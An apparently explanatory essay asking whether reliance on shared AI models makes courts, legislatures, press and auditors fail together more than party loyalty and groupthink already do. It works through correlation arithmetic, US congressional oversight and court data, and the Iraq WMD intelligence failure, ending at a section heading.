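# Does AI make society's checks on power fail together more than they already do?

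## What does it mean for checks on power to fail together?

A check on power is an institution that can expose, refuse or reverse an abuse of power. Courts strike down unlawful orders, legislatures withhold money and open inquiries, newspapers publish what officials want to hide, auditors trace spending, and civil servants can refuse illegal instructions. Most constitutions divide these jobs among several institutions, so that anyone who wants to abuse power has to get past all of them. How much protection this gives depends on whether the institutions fail at different times or together.

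Correlated failure means that checks on power fail on the same occasions more often than their separate failure rates would produce by chance. Some writers on AI risk fear that AI will increase it. If judges, legislative staff, reporters and auditors all come to rely on a few similar AI models, their institutions will share the models' blind spots. Skeptics answer that these institutions failed together long before AI chatbots existed. Party loyalty ties a legislature to a president, editors and ministers share opinions and sources, and frightened people fall silent at the same time. The human baseline is the amount of correlated failure among checks whose staff do not rely on AI.

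Writers on AI rarely argue directly about how often human checks on power already fail together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) states that systems built on humans are inherently less prone to correlated failure, but gives no evidence. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) concedes in passing, as skeptics argue, that human checks and balances also fail when enough people coordinate or share a blind spot.

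A second check adds protection only when it can succeed where the first one failed. If an auditor catches only the frauds that a newspaper would have caught anyway, the public is no safer than with the newspaper alone, however good the auditor's record is. An auditor who catches fewer frauds, but ones the newspaper would miss, adds more protection.

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for duplicating institutions. He argued, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), that a system's reliability rises geometrically as parts are added one by one. This is true only if the parts fail independently. Scott Sagan, who studied the guarding of nuclear sites, warned in a paper excerpted on the blog Farnam Street that parts designed to be independent may not be. Parts can also fail together without anyone coordinating the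 failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people separately wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

### The claim about AI

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) have a broader worry than shared models. They argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run them, and that AI gradually removes this need. Their discussion of law bears most directly on checks on power. People now write, interpret and enforce the laws that protect them from the state. AI may come to draft and interpret legislation and even decide cases, which would reduce human discretion in both the legislature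 and the courts. They also don't expect the economy, culture and the state to correct one another reliably, since problems in one can worsen problems in the others.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, describes seven ways AI could damage democratic institutions. One is belief homogenization. When many people draft, summarize and reason with a few similarly tuned models, the range of arguments in public life narrows, and people start to agree more because of the models' assumptions than because of shared evidence. Another is normative centralization. A government that buys a leading model also gets the developer's written rules for how the model behaves, including the developer's view of which requests and framings are legitimate. If one model family served all public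 institutions, it would standardize how they frame arguments, so the draft recommends buying from several suppliers.

The Toronto draft also argues that AI could weaken citizens' leverage in economic, ideological, political and military life at the same time. In the past, when one group captured the economy or the machinery of the state, opponents could usually push back through some other channel. The draft says that institutions are already imperfect and unequal and that AI can make this worse, which is closer to the skeptics' position than one might expect.

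Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the plainest example of separate checks sharing a model. One AI agent drafts a statute and another writes the judicial opinion that interprets it, and both run on the same company's base model. The statute and the opinion then carry the same reasoning and values, although a constitution assigns them to different branches. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes how checks can also fail together without a shared model. Transparency, answerability and the power to sanction each need an overseer who can follow what the overseen party is doing, so all three safeguards weaken together if an AI system in authority far outstrips its overseers.

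The claim that shared AI will make checks fail together needs four things to be true:

1. Many checks use AI for work that shapes their judgments.
2. The models err on the same questions and in the same direction.
3. Officials follow the models when the models are wrong.
4. The correlation that results is higher than the human baseline.

Writers tend to cite market concentration as evidence of how widely institutions use AI. Chin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. That is good evidence that customers share suppliers, but it gives little indication of how many judges or auditors are customers, or what they use the models for. In tests so far, different models' errors overlap a good deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that separately developed models may come to process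 information in similar ways, so institutions that buy from different companies may still get similar mistakes.

Whether officials follow a wrong model depends on the officials themselves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how one person's habit can become an institution's. For instance, a hospital adopts AI diagnosis without a proper procedure for verifying it, then reorganizes its departments around the system, leaving less room for human oversight. Several organizations may buy the same system and repeat the pattern. But an official who reads an AI draft critically and discards the bad parts keeps the model's errors out of the decision, however similar the model is to those used elsewhere.

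The other three premises do not show that checks fail together more with AI than with people alone. Suppose a legislator's aide used to take the party's line on every bill and now asks a model. The aide has exchanged one common cause (an influence that acts on several checks at once) for another. The legislature and the courts may begin to make the same errors if the courts use the same model, but otherwise the legislature may have become more independent than it was. Evidence that models make similar errors is not enough for the comparison, which also requires measuring how similar the errors of the people they replace were.

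### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose an official must get past four checks to abuse power, and each check fails 20% of the time. If the checks fail independently, all four fail together 0.16% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or in one attempt out of 625.

Correlation changes the later factors in that product. The beta-binomial model, a standard way to handle this, gives each occasion its own level of difficulty, which is the same for all four checks. Some abuses are easy to stop and some are nearly impossible, but the failure rate still averages 20%. The correlation between any two checks, r, measures how much difficulty varies between occasions. At r = 0.5, the first check still fails 20% of the time, but its failure suggests that the occasion is a hard one. The second check fails 60% of the time when the first has failed, the third fails 73% of the time when the first two have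 failed, and the fourth fails 80% of the time when the first three have failed. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 7.0% that all four checks fail.

At r = 0.8, the chance that all four checks fail together is about 14.4%. At r = 1, the four checks amount to a single check and the chance is 20%. That is the maximum in any model where each check fails 20% of the time, because four checks cannot all fail more often than one of them does.

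| Each check fails | Correlation r | All four fail | Effective number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.16% | 4 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.8% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 7.0% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 14.4% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6.9% | 1.2 |

These inputs are illustrative. Neither the 20% nor any value of r is a measurement of a real country's institutions.

As r rises from 0 to 1, no check becomes less reliable, but failures increasingly happen on the same occasions, and so do successes. All four checks succeed on 41% of occasions when they are independent and on 64% when r = 0.5. Having more successes on the same occasion does the public little good, since one would have been enough.

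Skeptics can use the 20% limit to argue that most of the harm is done before AI arrives. If party loyalty, shared sources and fear already correlate the checks' failures at r = 0.5, they have raised the rate of joint failure 44-fold, from 0.16% to 7.0%. AI would roughly double that rate if it pushed r to 0.8, and even perfect correlation would not triple it.

I think this is a good argument with two soft spots.

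Whether "most" is accurate depends on the unit. Moving from r = 0.5 to r = 0.8 adds 7.3 percentage points to the rate of joint failure, slightly more than the 6.9 that people had added. Measured by the number of abuses that get through, AI in this example does as much damage as all the human causes combined. The argument also depends on a high baseline. Starting from r = 0.2, where the rate of joint failure is 1.8%, a rise to r = 0.8 multiplies the rate almost eightfold.

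Greater accuracy can offset higher correlation. If AI halves each check's failure rate to 10% while raising r to 0.8, all four fail together about 6.9% of the time, just under the 7.0% in the human example. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) rightly warns that courts which all adopt one tool are open to correlated failure even if the tool is more accurate than every alternative, but such courts may still let through no more abuses than before. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay that disputes much of what Kulveit and colleagues conclude, stresses that human decision-makers are deeply flawed and that AI with the right aims could do much better.

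Each check's failure rate could also rise. Chin and colleagues cite research in which doctors who used AI continuously for colonoscopies became worse at finding precancerous growths. If officials lost skill in the same way and each check failed 30% of the time, the ceiling on the chance of all the checks failing together would rise to 30%.

The last column of the table gives the effective number of checks, meaning the number of fully independent checks that would give the same protection against shared error. For n checks, the formula is n/(1+(n−1)r), which *SynthAVE* (2026) applies to a panel of AI judges. Four checks are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones at r = 0.5 and about 1.2 at r = 0.8. Measured this way, the skeptics' case looks stronger, since the public has lost 2.4 checks to human causes and loses another 0.4 to AI.

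Adding institutions does not help much, because the effective number stays below 1/r however many there are. That limit is 2 at r = 0.5 and 1.25 at r = 0.8. A country whose courts, auditors and ombudsmen all answer to one party gains little from adding another body that does too. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI judges. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the limits for dependent sources in general tend to be remarkably low.

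An average correlation can mislead, though. Suppose the legislature, the civil service and the auditor always fail together, while one newspaper fails independently of them. Half of the six pairs then have a correlation of 1 and half have 0, so the average is still 0.5. But all four fail together only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), compared with 7.0% when the correlation is spread evenly. AI would change nothing by tying the first three more closely to one another, because they already always fail together, but if it tied the newspaper to them, all four could fail together as much as 20% of the time.

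### Four meanings of "more correlated"

In the arithmetic, "more correlated" means that all the checks fail together more often. People on both sides of the dispute also use the phrase to mean three other things, which can change independently.

AI can make more institutions fail together, including ones with no political connection. A ruling party may control the legislature and the civil service but not the press or the universities. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a small number of models underlying applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can appear across these fields. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes a shared fault from a disruption that starts in one service and spreads to others, and notes that correlation alone does not show that anything spread. If a court and a newspaper make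 the same mistake on the same day, the mistakes may have a common cause, or one institution may have copied the other. Using a variety of suppliers helps with a shared fault but does little about copying.

AI can also make it easier for one actor to steer many checks with a single decision. Kolt notes that companies could direct their AI agents to enforce some laws and neglect others to suit their business interests. No value of r would reveal this in advance, because the checks might behave as before on ordinary days and all fail on a day that somebody chose. The ceiling argument doesn't rule this out either, since a 20% average doesn't limit what happens on a day picked for its importance. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* argues that oversight is valuable because one party then finds it harder to fail silently, and several find it harder to fail together.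 Central steering makes coordinated failure easier. An official who must pressure hundreds of judges, editors and auditors runs the risk that one of them talks, while changing a model's instructions may involve far fewer people.

Recovery can slow down as well. When a newspaper gets something wrong, a rival can say so in public. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that conversations with AI are private, so people have no shared place to notice and dispute a slant that runs through millions of them. Recovery also takes people who still know how to do the work. Chin and colleagues recount how the payments company Klarna gave two-thirds of its customer-service chats to AI and cut its staff, then admitted that it had gone too far and resumed hiring. A company can hire again within months, but replacing experienced auditors or judges would presumably take longer. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*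 argues more hopefully that gradual harms leave time to understand them as they appear, and that powerful AI could help with the response.

### What counts as failing together

Much of the evidence on judgment concerns people inside one institution, such as judges on the same court. Correlation among those judges is different from correlation between the court and the press. If every judge on a court consults the same AI model, their decisions become more uniform, but the court is still one check, and it may fail at different times from the press.

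Uniformity inside an institution can still change how often that institution fails. If five judges decide by majority and each is wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time when their errors are independent, but 30% of the time when they always err together. In the four-check example, this uniformity would raise the court's failure rate without changing r. A study showing that AI makes judges more alike is therefore not yet evidence that courts and legislatures will fail on the same occasions, because that would require the same influence to reach both.

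Checks on power can also agree without sharing an error. Courts, auditors and newspapers may all leave a decision alone because it was lawful and the evidence for it was clear. Even on real abuses, the rate of agreement alone can't distinguish checks that share a serious weakness from checks that are good at their job. Two checks that each fail 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5, reach the same result on 84% of abuses. So do two independent checks that each fail about 9% of the time.

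To separate them, a researcher needs to know which results were wrong and needs a null model (an assumption about how often independent judges would agree). Tests of AI models usually come with an answer key, so error correlation (the tendency to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction) is fairly easy to compute. Courts and newspapers have no answer key, and they often disagree about whether a president's order was an abuse, as historians do later.

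## How far does party loyalty already make the branches of government act as one?

James Madison expected self-interest to keep the branches of government apart. In *Federalist 51*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, he wrote that officials in each branch need both the legal means and personal motives to resist the other branches. He thought ambition would supply the motive. An ambitious senator, for example, would resist a president who tried to take over the Senate's powers, because losing them would make the senator's own job less important. Madison also wanted officials to depend as little as possible on other branches for their pay, because judges who rely on legislators for their salaries are independent only in name.

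If the separation of powers works, anyone who abuses power faces several groups with separate reasons to stop them, even if nobody in those groups is especially virtuous. Political parties weaken this arrangement by giving officials in different branches a shared reason to want the same president to succeed.

### How parties changed the incentives

The best-known version of this argument is "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 *Harvard Law Review* article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes. It distinguishes unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and both chambers of Congress, from divided government, in which the other party holds at least one chamber. According to NYU Law Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, the article argues that Congress's interest in its own power is too weak to restrain a president whose party also controls Congress.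 Government has been unified more often than not since 1832.

*There is no separation of powers without divided government* (Drutman 2018) explains that the president defines the party's brand because the president is the only politician who runs nationwide. Legislators who expose a president of their own party damage that brand and may lose their seats, while letting some of Congress's authority slip away usually carries no such risk. *Can Enhanced Oversight Repair "The Broken Branch"?* (Kriner 2009) concludes that legislators' party interest and institutional interest align only under divided government. An exchange on the blog The Constitutionalist calls politicians who follow these incentives "situational constitutionalists", who defend Congress's powers when the other party holds the White House.

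Levinson and Pildes then extend the argument to the courts. Judges more readily uphold a president's action when Congress has authorized it or at least kept quiet about it. In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the authorization of force passed after the September 11 attacks was enough to justify military detentions, and the Bush administration later cited the same law to defend its surveillance program. When Congress won't resist a president of its own party, courts therefore lose one of their grounds for stopping him. This can happen even if every judge is impartial, so choosing less partisan judges would not fully solve the problem. Levinson and Pildes conclude that strongly independent judicial review may be possible only when the country needs it least.

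The law professor Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought parts of it were overstated. He pointed to Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, who tried to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president. Specter had little success, so his example also shows how hard it is for one dissenter to move a party.

### Do investigations depend on who controls Congress?

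Kriner and his fellow political scientist Eric Schickler identified every congressional investigation of the executive branch from 1898 to 2014, covering nearly 12,000 days of hearings. They report on the website Good Authority that Congress investigated more when the other party held the White House, and that the gap was widest when the parties were far apart, before 1937 and after 1980. In the decades between, Southern Democrats often sided with Republicans, and Congress regularly investigated presidents from the majority's own party. For example, J. William Fulbright, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, held hostile hearings on fellow Democrat Lyndon Johnson's interventions in Vietnam and the Dominican Republic. The constitutional division of powers was the same throughout, but party loyalty tied Congress to the president much more closely before 1937 and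 after 1980 than in between.

Kriner counted congressional hearings from March 2003 to April 2008 that included some criticism of how the Bush administration was running the Iraq war. Committees held just over one day of such hearings a month while Republicans controlled Congress, and about four times as many after Democrats took over in January 2007. Some of that increase had other causes. Kriner's estimates imply nearly three times as many critical hearings under divided government after adjusting for the number of days Congress sat, and about twice as many after also adjusting for casualties and major events in the war.

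Control of Congress changed only once in those years, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of party from the effects of other changes around the 2006 election. But many of the problems that Democrats investigated had existed before they took control. For example, wounded soldiers had been living in poor conditions at Walter Reed Army Medical Center for some time. At one of the few earlier hearings where the hospital was mentioned, the military was praised for its efforts to ease veterans back into civilian life.

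Some studies find a weaker or less consistent effect. David Mayhew counted only investigations that attracted heavy press coverage and found them about evenly spread between unified and divided government. But Kriner and Liam Schwartz updated his list, measured how long and intense each investigation was, and found a large increase under divided government, especially when the opposition majority was united. Parker and Dull's data for 1947 to 2004, described in LegBranch's *Bergdahl, Benghazi, and Beyond* (2014), show more and longer investigations under divided government in the House but not in the Senate. Their later article, *Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse*, finds that the type of committee and the discretion Congress has given agencies also matter.

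More hearings do not always mean better oversight of the executive. In a Brookings paper on the 100 most significant investigations of the executive between 1945 and 2012, Paul Light found that other factors predicted an investigation's quality and impact better than divided government did. Kriner quotes a Democratic congressman's complaint that the Republican-led House Armed Services Committee heard five hours of testimony on the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, while the House had heard 140 hours on whether Bill Clinton misused the White House Christmas card list. Party loyalty can make a legislature spend more time on a trivial abuse under the other party's president than on a serious one under its own.

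Votes on impeachment split even more sharply by party. In the Senate trials of Clinton in 1999 and Donald Trump in 2020 and 2021, senators from the president's party voted to convict on at least one charge 8 times out of 148, compared with 147 times out of 152 for senators from the other party. Seven of the eight defections came in the 2021 trial, after the attack on the Capitol. These figures don't show which side was right.

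Drutman goes further and calls the separation of powers "a dead letter without divided government". He notes that the Watergate investigation, the Church Committee's inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings all took place under divided government. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because government was divided in 20 of the 24 years from 1969 to 1992. Three events placed at random in those years would have a 58% chance of all falling under divided government. Fulbright's hearings on Vietnam contradict the claim, because he held them under a president of his own party.

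### Do judges follow the president who appointed them?

Judges with life tenure don't need a party's help to keep their jobs, so any tie to a president should be looser. *Supreme Court Justices' Loyalty to the President* (Epstein and Posner, 2016) still found that, in votes from 1937 to 2014, justices sided with the government more often while the president who appointed them was in office than under later presidents. The difference was much stronger among Democratic appointees, and it appeared even when a later president belonged to the same party, so party alone can't explain it. This kind of tie weakens when the appointing president leaves, whereas shared ideology can last for decades. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, by Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner, found that ideology influences Supreme Court votes and that its influence has grown.

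The Supreme Court under John Roberts is not unusually deferential to the president in the cases it hears in full. Feldman calculates in *How deferential is the Roberts court to presidential power?* that its justices have cast 49.39% of their votes for the United States when it was a party, compared with 63.01% under the previous chief justice, William Rehnquist. The Roberts court supports Republican administrations noticeably more than Democratic ones, but so does every justice Feldman could compare, including the Democratic appointees Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Kagan shows one of the largest differences, even though party loyalty would push her the other way. Differences in the cases that reach the court under each party may explain part of the court's gap.

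### Congress and the courts in 2025 and 2026

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026, and Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine Supreme Court justices. This was close to the situation that worried Levinson and Pildes.

Congress did little to stop Trump's use of executive power, though some Republicans opposed him. In October 2025 four Republican senators helped the Senate pass a resolution against his worldwide tariffs, but House Republican leaders had already blocked House votes on the tariffs. The next month Congress ordered the Justice Department to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, after four House Republicans joined Democrats to force a House vote over their leaders' objections. Trump dropped his opposition shortly before that vote.

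Federal trial courts resisted the administration more. The watchdog group Court Accountability examined 245 district court orders in challenges to the administration's policies and found that the administration won 41% of the time, The Daily Beast reported. Trump's own appointees sided with him more often than other Republican presidents' appointees did, which fits Epstein and Posner's finding.

The Supreme Court often undid that resistance in response to emergency applications, which are requests for a quick temporary ruling before the justices have heard the full case. It sided with the administration in 80% of its rulings on more than 30 such applications, according to the Brennan Center's *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Reigns Supreme in High Court Emergency Docket Decisions* (2026) put the administration's success rate above 75%.

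Neither percentage measures how often the Supreme Court would defer on a typical dispute. In the Politico article *Trump's grip on the Supreme Court seems to be slipping*, a former Justice Department lawyer points out that the administration chose which defeats to appeal. It filed no emergency appeals over its blocked actions against Harvard University and several law firms. Challengers can also pick their cases and their courts, so the 41% figure has the opposite problem. The record does show that trial judges and the Supreme Court often disagreed about the same policy, so the judiciary was not acting as a single check.

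In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's sweeping tariffs. At least two of the court's six conservatives must have joined the majority. Nine days earlier the House, whose leaders had blocked such votes for months, had voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the tariffs on Canada. The law professor Aziz Huq told ABA Journal that most of the justices are in sync with Trump where he advances the Republican Party's long-running political project, and contemptuous where they see him as at odds with it. If Huq is right, a president of the justices' own party can expect the least resistance from them when he abuses power to pursue goals they share.

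### Splits within parties

The legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues in *The Merits of Faction* that disagreement within parties matters more than which party controls which branch. In a post on the law blog Balkinization, he gives examples from united and divided government. In 2017 Republicans controlled the presidency and Congress but couldn't repeal the Affordable Care Act, because conservatives wanted to abolish it outright and centrists wanted to protect their constituents' coverage. In 2019 Democrats controlled the House under a Republican president, and disagreements among them delayed an impeachment inquiry for months and narrowed the charges.

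The record on lawmaking gives Elinson some support. Benjamin Schneer says in the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns* that divided government has reduced the number of significant laws by only about three per Congress since 1789, or about four if we count only from 1900.

However, splits in the president's party protect the public better against bad laws than against abuses of executive power. A president needs nearly all of his party's votes to repeal a health care law, so a few defectors can stop him. But he can impose a policy by executive order as long as Congress doesn't intervene, and a divided majority can easily fail to act. Elinson's examples make party control a less reliable guide to what Congress will do, but they don't refute the finding that Congress investigates a president less when his party controls it.

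Judicial appointments are one issue on which parties have stayed united. When Elinson wrote his post in September 2020, several Republican senators were uneasy about quickly replacing Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and he thought the outcome was in doubt. A month later, only one Republican voted against confirming Amy Coney Barrett. Elinson had anticipated that judicial appointments might be unusually good at uniting a party. This matters because appointments are also the main way a party gains influence over the courts.

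### A system that joins the branches on purpose

In Britain the executive and the legislature are supposed to work together. A prime minister holds office only with the support of the House of Commons, so the same party or coalition normally runs both. This would count as almost permanent unified government under Levinson and Pildes's reasoning.

British institutions compensate by giving the job of exposing failure to people outside the governing party. An opposition member chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which uses reports from the National Audit Office to examine government spending. An independent commission selects judges, so ministers have little influence over who sits on the Supreme Court. In 2019 the court ruled unanimously that Boris Johnson's suspension of Parliament was unlawful. Levinson and Pildes similarly proposed giving the minority party in the United States its own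 tools of oversight.

British parties can also replace a prime minister without giving up power. Dozens of Conservative ministers and aides resigned in July 2022 to force Boris Johnson out, and another Conservative succeeded him. Removing a US president takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Stephen Gardbaum argues, in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, that party and electoral systems can make branches of government more or less separate than the constitution does. For instance, a British government without a majority can face a more hostile legislature than a US president whose party controls Congress.

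### How strong a common cause is party?

None of these studies measures the correlation between failures of Congress and failures of the courts. A common cause such as party loyalty makes two checks' failures strongly correlated only when it has a large effect on both. Suppose government is unified half the time. Congress fails to stop 80% of abuses under unified government and 20% under divided government, while the Supreme Court, which is less affected by party, fails to stop 60% under unified government and 40% under divided government. If nothing else links them, the correlation between their failures is only 0.12. It would be 0.36 if party affected the Court as much as it affects Congress.

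With these invented figures, Congress and the court both fail on 48% of abuses under unified government and 8% under divided government, so the low average understates the risk in unified years. A president who can choose when to act will prefer those years.

Periods of unified government rarely last long. The president's party lost House seats in 18 of the 20 midterm elections from 1946 to 2022, and no such period since 1981 has lasted more than four years. Party influence over the courts lasts longer because judges stay on after the politicians who appointed them leave office. That influence can become much harder to reverse if elected leaders take full control of the courts.

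Party loyalty also has little effect on several checks. A president's party has no direct power over newspapers or auditors with protected jobs, although both may face other pressures. Madison expected the state and federal governments to control each other, and a state run by the opposition can still sue a president whom Congress won't investigate.

The greatest limit on this common cause is that the opposing party gains from exposing the president's failures. Kriner and Schickler (2014), in *Investigating the President*, examined 3,507 hearings on alleged misconduct between 1953 and 2006 and found that more days of such hearings lowered the president's approval rating. Because unpopular presidents also attract more investigations, Kriner and Schickler used the number of days Congress was in session to isolate the effect of the hearings. In a survey experiment, the same accusation did more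 damage when it came from a congressional committee. Another 9,761 oversight hearings, held without a specific allegation of misconduct, had no measurable effect on approval. The opposition therefore has more reason to look for scandals than to do routine supervision.

Elections strengthen this motive. *Congressional Investigations and the Electoral Connection* compares the Senate and House before and after the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913, which let voters elect senators directly. The Senate became much more likely to investigate under divided government, while the House, whose elections the amendment did not change, showed little difference. This is hard to reconcile with Parker and Dull, who found no such effect in the Senate after 1947, though the two studies cover different periods. The motive also persists despite practical obstacles. After Democrats won the House in 2018, its committees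 held 261 hearings overseeing the executive in 2019 and 144 in 2020, when the pandemic restricted meetings. Over the same period, the committees increased their oversight letters from 541 to 780, according to Reynolds and Gode (2021) in *Divided Government, Disruptive President*.

Party loyalty thus makes one side reluctant to look for a president's failures and the other side eager to find them. If both parties' staffs relied on an AI model with the same blind spot, the opposition would still want to expose a failure but might not notice it. Beliefs that both parties share can have the same effect, and a party has little to gain from exposing a mistake that its own leaders also made. In October 2002, for example, the Democratic-controlled Senate voted 77 to 23 to authorize war in Iraq.

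## Why did so many checks accept the claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003?

When the Senate voted for war in October 2002, the Bush administration was arguing that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. American intelligence agencies agreed, the British government had published similar claims, and leading newspapers had put them on their front pages. The claims were false. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and ended its nuclear program in 1991. Bush appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about these weapons.

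Nobody involved relied on AI, so the case can show how checks come to fail together without it. It cannot show how often they do, because researchers study Iraq precisely because so many checks failed there. The WMD Commission credited the same agencies with some solid successes elsewhere.

### What each check did

The agencies set out their joint view in a National Intelligence Estimate on October 1, 2002, after four Democratic senators requested one in September. An estimate typically takes three to six months, but officials assembled this one in about three weeks, largely from earlier papers. They also skipped the usual review by outside experts. One official later said those experts would only have been an "amen chorus". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the estimate with the raw reports behind it in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence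 Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The committee found that the evidence did not support most of the major judgments or was weaker than they claimed, though it thought the section on ballistic missiles was reasonable.

Ten days later, Congress authorized war, by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. In the House, 61% of Democrats voted no, compared with 3% of Republicans. But 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted yes, even though they had a political motive to look for flaws in a Republican president's case. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators had read past the estimate's five-page summary. Three of the four senators who had requested the estimate voted no.

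The New York Times reviewed its own coverage in an editors' note in May 2004. *The New York Times Mea Culpa* (AlterNet, 2004) quotes the editors' admission that they had been too eager for scoops, had displayed alarming claims prominently and had sometimes buried articles that questioned them. One reporter, Judith Miller, wrote or co-wrote three of the five articles that the editors singled out as misleading (Younge, *New York Times admits failures in run up to war*).

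The British government published a dossier in September 2002 claiming that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order. RFE/RL (2004) reported that the Butler Review, an official inquiry led by the former civil service chief Lord Butler, found that much of Britain's intelligence was unreliable and that the dossier omitted vital warnings about the intelligence's limits. Intelligence agencies in countries that opposed the war did not necessarily do better. David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, told the Senate in January 2004 that German intelligence had also believed Iraq had the weapons.

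### One source counted several times

The clearest common cause was a single informant, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who told German intelligence officers that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories. American analysts had no direct access to him, and the Defense Department service that received his reports did little more than translate them and pass them on. His story became the main basis for the American judgment about the laboratories. Britain also received his story from Germany, and the Butler Review later found this reporting seriously flawed (Cordon, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence 'Seriously Flawed'*). Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003, and the press carried his speech around the world. In 2011 Curveball admitted he had made up the story.

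Nearly all the evidence for the laboratories came from one man, so the effective number of checks on the claim was close to one. Someone who heard the claim from the CIA, the British government, Powell and a newspaper could easily have counted four confirmations.

Other claims gained support through circular reporting. On September 8, 2002, the New York Times reported, citing administration officials, that Iraq had tried to import thousands of aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. Vice President Dick Cheney cited the article on television that same day, and National Security Advisor Condoleezza Rice said in another interview that the tubes were really suited only to nuclear programs. Later that month, Bush repeated the 45-minute claim in a radio address and credited it to the British government.

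Iraqi exiles were a source for both officials and reporters. The New York Times editors acknowledged that the paper and the administration had both fallen for misinformation from exiles, and named Ahmed Chalabi, who was campaigning for Saddam Hussein's overthrow. But the New York Review of Books found that only one of Times reporter Judith Miller's prewar front-page stories based on defectors' accounts had come through Chalabi.

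Even the agencies' count of who agreed was misleading. In the estimate, they wrote that most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges that enrich uranium. That majority included two agencies that specialize in collecting intercepts and satellite images and do not weigh all the evidence. Of the four that did, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while the Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably were not.

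### Estimates built on estimates

Analysts also based new conclusions on their own earlier ones, which the Senate committee calls layering. They judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and might have stocked up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents. They based this largely on an earlier judgment that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They had based that judgment on another, that the presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.

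If the analysts had been 70% sure of each of these three steps and had no other evidence, the conclusion would have been only about 34% likely (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Policymakers who read the estimate could not correct for this, because the agencies gave them the conclusion without the uncertainty of the earlier steps.

### Groupthink, secrecy and fear

The Senate committee traced many of these mistakes to groupthink, in which people conform their opinions to what they believe the group thinks. Iraq had lied to inspectors about its weapons before 1991, and its nuclear progress had surprised the agencies. When UN inspectors left in 1998, the agencies lost their best source of information and had no informant inside Iraq reporting on the weapons. Analysts expected Iraq to restart its programs, so they interpreted ambiguous purchases as signs that it had. Managers told intelligence collectors to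 find out where the weapons were, but never whether they existed. Hardly any discovery could have counted against the theory, because analysts assumed that informants who denied Iraq had weapons were lying or didn't know, and when they found little evidence, they concluded that Iraq was hiding it well.

Secrecy then kept people from correcting one another. The CIA did not tell most biological weapons analysts at other agencies about doubts over two of the main sources on the mobile laboratories. It tested the aluminum tubes without inviting the Energy Department's experts, and a CIA analyst told the committee that the agency had been trying to prove some things it wanted to prove. George Tenet, who ran the CIA and oversaw the other agencies, said he learned of the dispute over the tubes only in September 2002, although analysts had been arguing about them since spring 2001. Keeping agencies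 apart can make their judgments more independent, but these agencies shared their conclusions while withholding many of their doubts.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 pushed everyone's errors in the same direction. Critics had blamed the agencies for failing to "connect the dots", and the committee thought this criticism had probably reinforced the bias about Iraq. CIA officials also told the committee that terrorism analysts now felt obliged to reach firmer conclusions, even when the evidence was poor. Legislators and editors probably also saw a false alarm as safer than missing a real threat, after an attack that had killed nearly 3,000 people.

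British investigators put less weight on groupthink. Philip Davies observes in *Britain's Spy Machinery* that the Butler Review made no sweeping finding of groupthink or layering and mostly found causes specific to Iraq. If the review was right about Britain, agencies with somewhat different habits reached the same wrong answer, which makes their shared sources look more important.

### Why the dissenters did not stop it

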